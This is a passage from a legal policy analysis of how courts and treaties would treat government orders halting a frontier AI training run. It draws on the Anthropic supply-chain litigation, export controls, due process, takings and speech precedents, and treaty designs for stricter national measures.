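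On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public, given it no chance to respond first, and misapplied the statute. It also found their stated reasons implausible. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access or change a deployed model. The day after finalizing the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract.

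By contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, while the case was pending. The judges reasoned that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

On September 25, the same panel upheld the designation 2-1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to keep it from functioning. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. One judge in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical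 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law targets deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two outcomes are compatible. But the courts disagreed about the Constitution on nearly the same facts. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had led to its punishment, while the D.C. Circuit said the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

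In one respect, a halt order should be easier for a developer to challenge than the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. Courts give the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but stopping a private company's work for itself is regulation. A judge who let the test run continue would not be forcing the military to use anything. The government could still quote the September majority's view that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

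The timing would matter as much as the law. On the California timetable, the developer could restart after 24 days, on day 84, having spent $144 million on idle chips. On the Washington timetable, it would lose in court after 200 days, having spent $1.2 billion on them.

### Export orders and the fate of Legion's suit

Most lawsuits challenging federal agency actions rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It lets a court set aside an action that exceeds the agency's legal authority, violates required procedures, or is *arbitrary and capricious*, which roughly means that the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that don't fit the evidence.

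The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions under it from all these forms of APA review. A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, since courts do not assume that Congress meant to block such claims. It can also argue that the order is *ultra vires*, or beyond the agency's power. But in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a case about a Chinese clothing manufacturer on an export blacklist, the D.C. Circuit held that a company making this argument must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition that is clear and mandatory. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass" because they rarely succeed.

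The standard of review affects a company's chances of defeating an order like the one in June. Under ordinary review, a court could reject Commerce's theory that answering a foreigner's prompt exports the model simply because another reading of the rules is better. In an ultra vires case, Commerce might win with a reading that is merely arguable. A company would have a stronger argument under the emerging-technology provision if Commerce skipped the identification process that Congress required.

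Legion sued the US on June 23. It is an American company, but some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export statute. It also argued that the model or its answers were "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay notes that IEEPA, the sanctions statute, protects such materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

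A week later Commerce lifted the order, so Legion no longer needed an injunction. No ruling in the case has been reported. Lifting the order does not automatically end such a suit. The government must also show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur, because otherwise an agency could avoid review by withdrawing each order just before a judge ruled. Commerce would struggle to show this because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. But Legion would have to show that it was likely to be affected again.

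Even a victory might have helped only Legion. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Anthropic might have had to restore access for Legion's engineers while keeping everyone else's Canadian staff out. The Court did not decide whether judges can still cancel an agency's action for everyone under the APA, but the export statute bars that remedy. The limit on injunctions would matter little if the government ordered only one developer to halt. If it halted the whole industry, each developer might have to sue for itself or join a class action.

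### Winning, then receiving a second order

When a company can bring an APA claim, the agency's reasons are often the easiest thing to attack, because a judge can check them without deciding how dangerous the activity is. The WuXi ruling is an example. The Pentagon had said that a Chinese state-owned group held 5.32% of the company, but that figure was the share of a fund's assets invested in WuXi. The fund owned about 0.001% of WuXi.

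*Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010) is the best precedent for challenging an industry-wide halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April, killing 11 workers, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Companies that supplied the rigs sued. On June 22, less than a month after the moratorium began, Judge Martin Feldman issued a preliminary injunction blocking it. He found that the department had not explained why one accident justified stopping 33 other rigs, and that its report wrongly implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium.

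The appeals court refused to stay the injunction, but on July 12 Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued another with much the same effect and a fuller explanation. Drilling remained suspended until the government lifted the second moratorium in October. Feldman held the department in contempt, and in 2012 the appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first moratorium.

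If the test run's developer won on day 74 because officials had misread a test result, officials could correct the error and issue a new order on day 80. The WuXi injunction similarly lets the Pentagon list the company again if the Pentagon describes the evidence accurately. A ruling that no statute authorizes a halt would protect the developer for longer, because officials could not fix that problem by revising their justification.

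Agencies can also lose. In December 2025 a court in Massachusetts canceled the administration's pause on all federal approvals for offshore wind, calling it arbitrary and unlawful, but the pause had already lasted almost 11 months. The government dropped its appeal in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit* (2026).

### An old statute and a major question

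A developer would also argue that Congress never authorized anyone to stop AI training. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation before agencies can approve or reject AI models. The closest case is probably *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). During the COVID-19 pandemic, a health agency banned many evictions under a 1944 law that mentioned fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court let landlords resume evictions, reasoning that Congress would have granted such a power more clearly.

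An order to shut down a training cluster under a law about radio stations would have much the same weakness. The major questions doctrine is less likely to help a developer challenge an order aimed at one company, because halting one run has less economic effect than banning evictions across most of the country. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The government would therefore describe the halt as a security measure against a single model, and the developer would describe it as the start of AI licensing.

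### Notice and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the burden on the government. In an emergency, officials can act first and hear objections later.

In the California order, Lin found no emergency in Anthropic's case and held that the company should have had a chance to respond first. This mattered, Lin wrote, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency. It also found that the lack of earlier notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had responded to a later notice without changing Hegseth's mind.

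In the test run, an official who fears what the model will do on day 120 has time on day 60 to give two days' notice. The government might object that notice would let the developer copy its checkpoint to another cluster before the order arrived. Courts accept a similar argument when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank account without notice. That argument would justify a brief emergency order to preserve the weights, but not necessarily a long halt without a hearing.

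Some of the evidence may be classified, particularly if it came from spies or the government's classified tests of AI models. A judge can read such evidence without showing it to the developer. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. Another appeals court has suggested giving the affected party an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the classified material.

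The government can lose even when it relies on secret evidence. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended five offshore wind projects, including Revolution Wind, because of classified findings about national security. By early February, federal judges had let all five resume. But officials had studied those turbines for years, and a judge might hesitate to overrule a secret assessment of a new kind of cyber weapon. Keeping that assessment from the AI developer would also make technical mistakes harder to catch, because the developer would be the party best able to find them.

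### Paying for idle chips

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The developer still owns its equipment and weights during a halt, so it would have to argue that the restriction was severe enough to count as a taking.

The precedents favor the government. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The mine owners sought compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused it because the government had not taken possession of the mines. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the Court also held that a 32-month ban on building, far longer than a 14-day pause in training, was not automatically a taking.

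The developer would have a much stronger takings claim if the government took over the chips for its own use. But a takings claim would normally lead to payment rather than an injunction. It would also make irreparable harm harder to show, because a developer that expects compensation for the $84 million cannot easily argue that the money is lost forever.

### Are weights and training speech?

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the licensing rules were a *prior restraint*, meaning that a person needed official permission before speaking. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the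 case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again.

Other courts gave code less protection. A judge in Washington upheld a decision that Philip Karn needed a license to export encryption code on a disk, even though the same code could be exported in a printed book without one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that the government may regulate what code does if it has a sufficiently important reason.

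Mark and Scher conclude from this history that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. A researcher can read an algorithm and learn from it, whereas weights mainly specify what a machine calculates. A developer could reply that it chooses the training data and the values the model will express, somewhat as an editor chooses what to publish. This argument works better against an order to change a model's opinions than against an order to stop the computation.

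A halt order would not prevent the developer from publishing its code or describing its methods. The government would argue that the order regulates conduct, like an order closing a printing plant because of a gas leak. Even if a court saw some effect on speech, it might apply intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court used in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect users' data and did not consider the government's classified evidence.

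The developer's best speech claim would be that the official ordered the halt in retaliation for the developer's public criticism of the administration. The California ruling would support that claim if the criticism was a substantial reason for the order. The government could then try to prove that it would have halted the run anyway. Worrying test results from before the criticism would be its best evidence.

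### Interim relief in EU courts

EU courts apply a similar test, but companies find it harder to satisfy. Suing the European Commission does not suspend its decision. The court's president can suspend it if the company has an arguable case, faces serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and has interests that outweigh those on the other side. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable, because the company may be able to claim damages later. The company usually has to show that the loss threatens its survival, and an $84 million loss would not threaten a large developer's survival.

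An EU court may refuse to suspend an order even if it would cause irreparable harm. In March 2024 the vice-president of the EU's Court of Justice accepted that having to publish information about its advertising would probably cause Amazon such harm, but refused to suspend the duty because the public interest in the new law was greater. A developer would therefore have less chance of quick relief there than in California. A challenge to a national regulator's halt order would normally go to that country's own courts.

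### Order first or court first

Congress could make a halt effective at once and leave the developer to sue, as both House bills would. The developer would then lose $6 million for every day the court took, and officials would have little reason to hurry. Congress could instead require officials to get a judge's approval first, but training would continue while they waited.

A halt order that takes effect immediately is clearly better when a model is already attacking hospitals. When the order rests on a forecast about day 120, waiting two days for a judge adds little risk, and requiring prior approval would force officials to organize their evidence. A judge might have rejected the Pentagon's claim about disabling Claude after even a short hearing. But judges are not AI experts, and the D.C. Circuit's deference suggests that some would approve almost any request involving national security,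 which would make prior approval a weaker safeguard than it seems.

Surveillance law offers a compromise. The attorney general can authorize emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let an official stop the test run on day 60 but require a judge's approval to keep it stopped after day 67. If the judge rejected a mistaken order on the last day, it would cost the developer $42 million in idle chips, compared with $270 million for a provisional order lasting the full 45 days under the FRONTIER Act. The official would have to present the evidence within a week, and the developer could resume from its checkpoint if the order were lifted.

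## Treaty clauses on stricter national halts

A halt order that a national court upholds might still violate the country's international commitments. No government has yet made a treaty commitment about when to stop AI training, but pressure for one is growing. Perez reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

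A treaty could set up a body to make *international findings*, which are formal rulings that a model has met a trigger for a halt. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether a country may stop a training run before the body has ruled, or after it has found no danger.

### The default: a state may act at home

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled on Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. It reasoned that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." Lawyers disagree about how far this principle covers conduct abroad, but it is well established for a state's regulation of its own territory. A government may therefore stop a computation in a data center within its borders unless it has accepted a rule against doing so.

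Customary law may even favor a halt. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. A government that knowingly let a model on its territory keep attacking foreign hospitals could face a similar claim.

No AI treaty changes this default. The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and it imposes no duties aimed at general-purpose models. It needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework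 Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which has entries up to at least mid-June, lists no date on which it took effect for the EU.

The United States and China have agreed only to start talks about AI. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which repeats a Reuters report, mentions a next round in November. A national halt therefore does not require an international finding.

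### Trade and investment promises

Trade agreements are the most likely source of a treaty rule against a halt. The World Trade Organization's agreement on goods mostly concerns imports and exports, which an order to stop a computation does not restrict. Its agreement on services could matter more, because in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that US laws against online gambling broke a US commitment to open that market, reasoning that a total ban works like a quota of zero. A foreign cloud company renting out chips in Texas might make the same argument about a ban on training. But halting one run is much narrower than banning a whole service, and a developer training on its own chips is not selling a service.

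The WTO agreements also have exceptions. One allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the government does not discriminate arbitrarily. Another allows action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed situations, such as a war or an emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided it could check for itself whether such an emergency existed. Evidence that a hostile state was about to steal the model's weights might satisfy a panel. If officials fear that the model will escape its American developer, the exception for life and health fits better.

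Trade disputes are also slow. A complaining government must normally allow 60 days for consultations before it can request a panel, and by then the test run would have reached day 120.

Many investment treaties let foreign investors claim compensation directly from a government. If a foreign fund owned 10% of the test run's developer, the fund's share of the $180 million cost of a 30-day halt would be $18 million. Tribunals often accept regulation that protects the public and treats everyone alike. In July 2016, for example, a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over rules on cigarette packaging.

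Later that month another tribunal considered India's cancellation of a contract for satellite spectrum. It accepted that security needs justified taking back about 60% of the spectrum, but held India liable for the rest. A government that halted a run for longer than its evidence supported could also be held liable, but the usual remedy is money rather than an order to let the run restart.

### Minimum, conditional and uniform treaties

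A *stricter-measures clause* determines whether parties may go further than a treaty requires. Existing treaties suggest three designs.

A minimum treaty sets a standard that any party may exceed. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the plainest wording. Under paragraph 11 of its Article 2, "Parties may take more stringent measures than those required by this Article". The European Community did so in the 1990s, setting its deadline for ending most CFC production a year earlier than the protocol's.

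The protocol also shows why this freedom matters when joint decisions are slow. The parties can tighten the limits for everyone, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. But the secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified. On that timetable, a 120-day training run would end long before a new limit applied.

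The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is slightly more restrictive. Article 4(11) allows "additional requirements that are consistent with the provisions of this Convention" if they also comply with international law and better protect health and the environment (InforMEA, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*). A country challenging a stricter measure could therefore still rely on trade law. If one party bans imports of a waste and notifies the others, the Convention also requires them not to allow exports of that waste to it.

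Article 22 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), which was opened for signature in Vilnius, also preserves each party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection". Article 16 requires parties to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. But the convention mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would have little bearing on a frontier training run. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), it also does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

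A *conditional* treaty allows stricter measures only if the country can justify them. Under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, a country may go beyond what the World Health Organization (WHO) advises, but its measures must "not be more restrictive of international traffic" than reasonable alternatives that would protect health just as well. A country that significantly disrupts traffic must inform the WHO within 48 hours, give its scientific reasons, and review the measure within three months. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, dozens of governments restricted travel against the WHO's advice, and many did not report their reasons as required.

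The WTO's agreement on sanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, lets members set stricter rules than international standards "if there is a scientific justification". The EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle tested this condition. In 1995 the international food standards body approved limits for several of the hormones by 33 votes to 29. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The United States then imposed extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, but the EU kept the ban.

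Such a condition would be hard to meet for an unfinished AI model because nobody can reliably predict its eventual abilities. The sanitary agreement partly solves this problem by allowing a member to act provisionally on the information it has when the science is insufficient. The member must then seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

A *uniform* treaty forbids parties to be stricter. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state's own rules for ships passing through its waters "shall not apply to the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships". On those subjects, the state may enforce only generally accepted international standards. Without this limit, a ship might have to meet different construction rules along every coast it passed. Countries may still set stricter rules for ships that fly their own flag.

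The EU's AI Act is a closer example, although it is a regulation adopted under a treaty rather than a treaty itself. According to its opening recital, the act prevents member states from imposing "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the act authorizes them. A developer could cite this against a French or German halt order. But many developers would also like to argue that the act does not cover research before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the act is also less likely to stop a member state from regulating that research.

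### The 737 MAX, March 11 to 13, 2019

In aviation, the country that designs an aircraft certifies it, and under the Chicago Convention of 1944 other countries generally recognize airworthiness certificates that meet international standards. But each country has sovereignty over its own airspace, so it can keep an aircraft out before the certifying country acts.

A 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people, less than five months after another crashed off Indonesia, killing 189. China grounded its fleet of about 96 on March 11. The FAA, the US regulator that had certified the aircraft, said that day that the plane was still airworthy. Britain and then the EU's aviation safety agency suspended flights on March 12, while the FAA's acting head said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft." On March 13 Canada grounded the aircraft, citing satellite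 data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA did the same a few hours later, citing similar data and evidence from the crash site.

The countries that grounded the plane first were right to do so, because investigators found that in both crashes flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty data from a single sensor. The early groundings did not break up the system of shared certification, and they probably made it harder for the FAA to keep refusing to ground the plane.

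National decisions also differed on when flights could resume. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and the EU agency in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Chinese officials cited safety. Some observers suspected that the trade dispute with Washington also played a part, but outsiders could not easily tell. China was free to make its own decision, so it could act two days before the FAA and then wait 26 months longer to resume flights.

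The comparison with AI works best for the country that hosts the training cluster. Dozens of countries had MAX aircraft in their airspace, and each could ground them. Only the host country can readily stop a training run by law, so other countries could do little more than refuse the finished model or put pressure on the host.

### Two draft treaties

Published drafts of AI treaties rely on national governments to stop training runs. In the plan Barnett discusses, states carry out the restrictions at home, and international inspectors verify them so that each country can trust that its rivals are complying.

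That plan draws on a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At its assumed speed, the test run would pass the approval threshold in about four minutes and the ban threshold in about seven hours. By day 60 it would have reached about 200 times the ban threshold. The United States would have to halt it, and the developer could resume only with permission from the treaty's technical body.

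The MIRI draft has no clause on stricter national measures, which would matter mainly for smaller runs. Suppose France wanted to stop a run of 10²³ operations in Paris that American and Chinese inspectors had approved. The draft's technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, but no article expressly allows or forbids France to act first. International law would, by default, let France stop the run.

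A developer with a smaller model might cite Article IV(3) against a national halt, since it says companies "may conduct" runs below 10²² operations without the technical body's oversight or approval. The more natural reading is that French law still applies to these runs, and one added sentence saying so would remove the doubt.

The MIRI draft allows the director-general of the international technical body to tighten the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and the council's initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto.

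An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), expressly lets states add their own rules. It also proposes a ban above 10²⁴ operations, but Article XI begins "Nothing in this Treaty affects the right of any State" to regulate by other criteria. These include "the presence of certain dangerous capabilities", the trigger most officials would want to use. States could also add rules for models below the ban, as long as those rules did not interfere with the treaty's obligations.

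The clause has a small weakness because it protects "regulations", and a developer might argue that an order against one company is not a regulation. But another article in Miotti's draft requires each country to develop and regularly test the capacity to stop a training run. A country with that capacity could stop a run before anyone else agreed that this was necessary.

### Should a treaty allow stricter halts?

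Speed is the most obvious reason to allow stricter national halts. The host government can get the developer's logs and send officials to the site within hours, while an international body may first have to negotiate access. A government that is free to act alone can also stop a run when the international body is blocked. Under a veto like the one in MIRI's draft, China might block a finding against an American model because the same reasoning would stop a Chinese one, or the United States might block a finding against a Chinese model to protect its own.

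Perez's example of an escalator accident in Massachusetts suggests that letting every country stop a training run does not ensure that any of them will. Riders walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes, although any of them could have pressed the stop button.

Governments could use safety as an excuse to hurt foreign competitors. This is a real risk where a country hosts another country's developer, as Southeast Asian countries reportedly do for Alibaba and ByteDance. The risk is smaller when the developer is domestic, because a halt would harm the government's own industry. A duty to treat foreign and domestic developers alike would address the clearest abuses, but it would be hard to apply in a country with no frontier developers of its own, because there would be no domestic developer to use as a comparison.

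The effect on bargaining is harder to judge. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race to superintelligence as a coordination problem in which states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A country that halts alone gives up part of its lead and may have less to offer in negotiations. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up during an American pause.

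That is a good reason for a government to hesitate before halting a run alone, but it does little to justify a treaty that forbids such halts. A government would be reluctant to join a treaty that barred it from stopping a run on its own soil that it believed was dangerous. It might also be unable to withdraw in time. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, about three times the planned length of the test run.

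If national agencies often halted runs and then found nothing, other governments might ignore their warnings. A sudden, unexplained halt could also lead a rival to suspect a breakthrough and speed up its own work. Publishing the reasons for a halt and fixing its end date would reduce both problems, but would not compensate the developer for its idle chips.

Existing treaties suggest that a minimum standard with procedural duties would work better than a uniform rule. In the hormone dispute and the early months of COVID-19, governments that feared for their citizens' health kept stricter measures despite treaty conditions. A uniform rule on AI would probably fail in the same way where disagreement was most serious. Duties to give notice and reasons are easier to obey, though governments neglected those too during COVID-19.

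### A clause for the test run

A clause along these lines might read:

1. A Party may halt a training run on its territory on stricter grounds than this Agreement requires, whether or not the Body has made a finding.
2. The Party shall give the Body and the other Parties its reasons within 48 hours. It may withhold secrets if it supplies a summary.
3. The halt shall end after 30 days unless the Party renews it and answers any contrary finding by the Body.
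4. The Party shall treat domestic and foreign developers alike.
5. During the halt, no other Party shall let the developer continue that run on its territory unless the Body permits it.

Paragraph 5 adapts the Basel Convention's rule on waste exports to checkpoints. Without it, a developer ordered to halt could copy its latest checkpoint to a cluster in another member country and continue training there. But if one country halts a run by mistake, the paragraph also bans the run in other member countries, which is why the treaty body can lift the ban there.

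Suppose the treaty is in force and sets a dangerous capability as its trigger. On day 60 of the test run, US officials have worrying test results but no international finding. They halt the run, and on day 75 the body finds that the model has not met the trigger. What the treaty allows depends on its design:

| Treaty design | Day 60, before any finding | Day 75, after a finding of no danger |
|---|---|---|
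| Minimum | The US may halt the run | The halt may continue |
| Conditional | The US may halt the run if it can justify this and no milder measure would work | The halt may continue if the US can still justify it |
| Uniform | The US must wait for the body | The US must let training continue |
| Draft clause | The US may halt the run but must give reasons by day 62 | The halt may continue until day 90, when the US must answer the finding to renew it |

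Under the draft clause, the developer could ask the body on day 75 for permission to continue in another member country. The United States could still try to keep the checkpoint in the country through export controls. If the halt ended on day 90, the idle chips would have cost $180 million and the run would finish on day 150.

The clause would only prevent other parties from treating a stricter national halt as a breach of the treaty. An American official would still need authority under US law to order one. The clause also would not bind countries outside the treaty, so a developer with access to a large enough cluster in one of them could still move the run there.

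## How an international finding would take effect in domestic law

If a treaty body found that the test run's model had a dangerous capability, that finding alone would not stop the run in most countries. It might oblige the government to act, but the developer is bound by national law, so someone with authority under that law would still have to order the halt.

A few countries are more open to international decisions. Under the Dutch constitution, a resolution of an international institution can bind everyone once the government has published it, if its content is suitable. Even there, a finding that directed governments to stop a run might not bind the company doing the training.

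### Medellín and the missing statute

The leading American case concerned José Medellín, a Mexican national on death row in Texas. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell him and 50 other Mexican nationals about their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush declared in 2005 that state courts would give effect to the ruling, but Texas's highest criminal court refused.

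Medellín lost by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Nobody disputed that the international court's ruling bound the United States internationally. But a treaty obligation becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty is *self-executing*, meaning its terms show an intention to operate as law without a statute. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. The president could not use a memorandum in place of the missing statute, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

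A treaty in which the United States "undertakes to halt" dangerous runs would probably not be self-executing, meaning courts could not enforce it without legislation from Congress. The drafters could try to make it self-executing, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to accept that. Congress could also give legal force to a whole class of findings in advance. It has done so for investment tribunals, whose monetary awards federal law treats like final state-court judgments.

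The Court left the president free to comply by other lawful means. For the test run, those means would be export controls, the Defense Production Act and the other existing statutes. A finding could be valuable evidence for an order under one of them, but it would not widen the power the statute grants.

### A pesticide and a 45 mph speed limit

A finding about a model would be more like the decisions treaty members make to administer an agreement than like the court ruling on past conduct at issue in Medellín's case.

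The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, of which 7,659 could be new production, and said countries should take existing stocks into account. The EPA authorized the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the American stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the whole allowance.

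In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the environmental group. Judge Raymond Randolph imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, followed by a meeting at which the three countries agreed on a 45 mph speed limit. Nobody, he argued, would say the agreement had changed American law. If decisions by a treaty's parties were law, he reasoned, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let treaties change without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court interpreted the Clean Air Act to avoid that problem, so it never decided whether Congress could pass a law making such decisions binding.

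Congress has come close to giving future international decisions effect in domestic law. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments" that the parties adopt later, which need no new Senate vote. A statute for halting training runs could define its trigger to include later international findings in the same way. Congress was more cautious with methyl bromide, for which it tied the EPA to the treaty's schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998.

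### The president's power over UN sanctions

Congress has passed a standing law to carry out one kind of international decision, a UN Security Council call for measures short of armed force, such as a trade embargo. When the Council makes such a call, section 287c of the *United Nations Participation Act*, as published by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), allows the president to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals.

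The president "may" act but does not have to, and Congress can withdraw the power. In 1971 Congress let chrome imports from Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) resume despite a Security Council embargo, and it did not restore the ban until 1977.

The Act would be of little use against the test run. A finding by an AI treaty body would not be a Security Council decision, and the United States could veto any attempt to turn it into one. As with IEEPA, the wording fits a foreign laboratory renting American chips much better than an American developer. The government could cite the Act's reference to dealings "involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but if that phrase covered purely domestic dealings, a Security Council decision could give the president power over nearly the whole American economy. Congress could copy the Act's design for AI, but the new law would need to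 mention domestic training.

### Kadi: a court asks for the evidence

UN terrorism lists are the closest existing equivalent to an international finding about a named developer. When a Security Council committee adds a name, every UN member must freeze that person's assets. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his funds.

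A lower EU court held that it had almost no power to review the asset freeze, because the EU was carrying out a Security Council decision. The European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008) reversed that ruling. The judges reviewed the EU regulation, not the UN resolution, and held that the EU had violated Kadi's rights by never disclosing the evidence. Officials could freeze the money without warning, because a freeze depends on surprise, but they had to give reasons as soon as possible afterwards. The court kept the freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct its procedure.

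The EU had argued that Kadi could ask the UN committee to remove him from its list. The European Court of Justice did not accept this as a substitute for a court, because the procedure was diplomatic, every member of the committee had a veto, and the committee did not have to explain a refusal.

The EU listed Kadi again, and in July 2013 the court annulled that decision too. The judges examined each stated reason and found none supported by evidence, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). The European Commission had only the UN's summary. By then the UN had removed Kadi from its list.

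European officials who halted a run because of an international finding would need the international body's test results, or at least a way to get them once the developer objected. A judge might demand less than in the Kadi case, which involved a freeze on all of a person's assets, because pausing one project is a much lighter burden.

### Ahmed: two orders, two different faults

The United Nations Act 1946 lets the British government carry out Security Council measures without a vote in Parliament, by Order in Council, a form of executive legislation. The debates of 1946 concerned sanctions against aggressive states. The UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010) notes that nobody mentioned coercive measures against Britain's own citizens.

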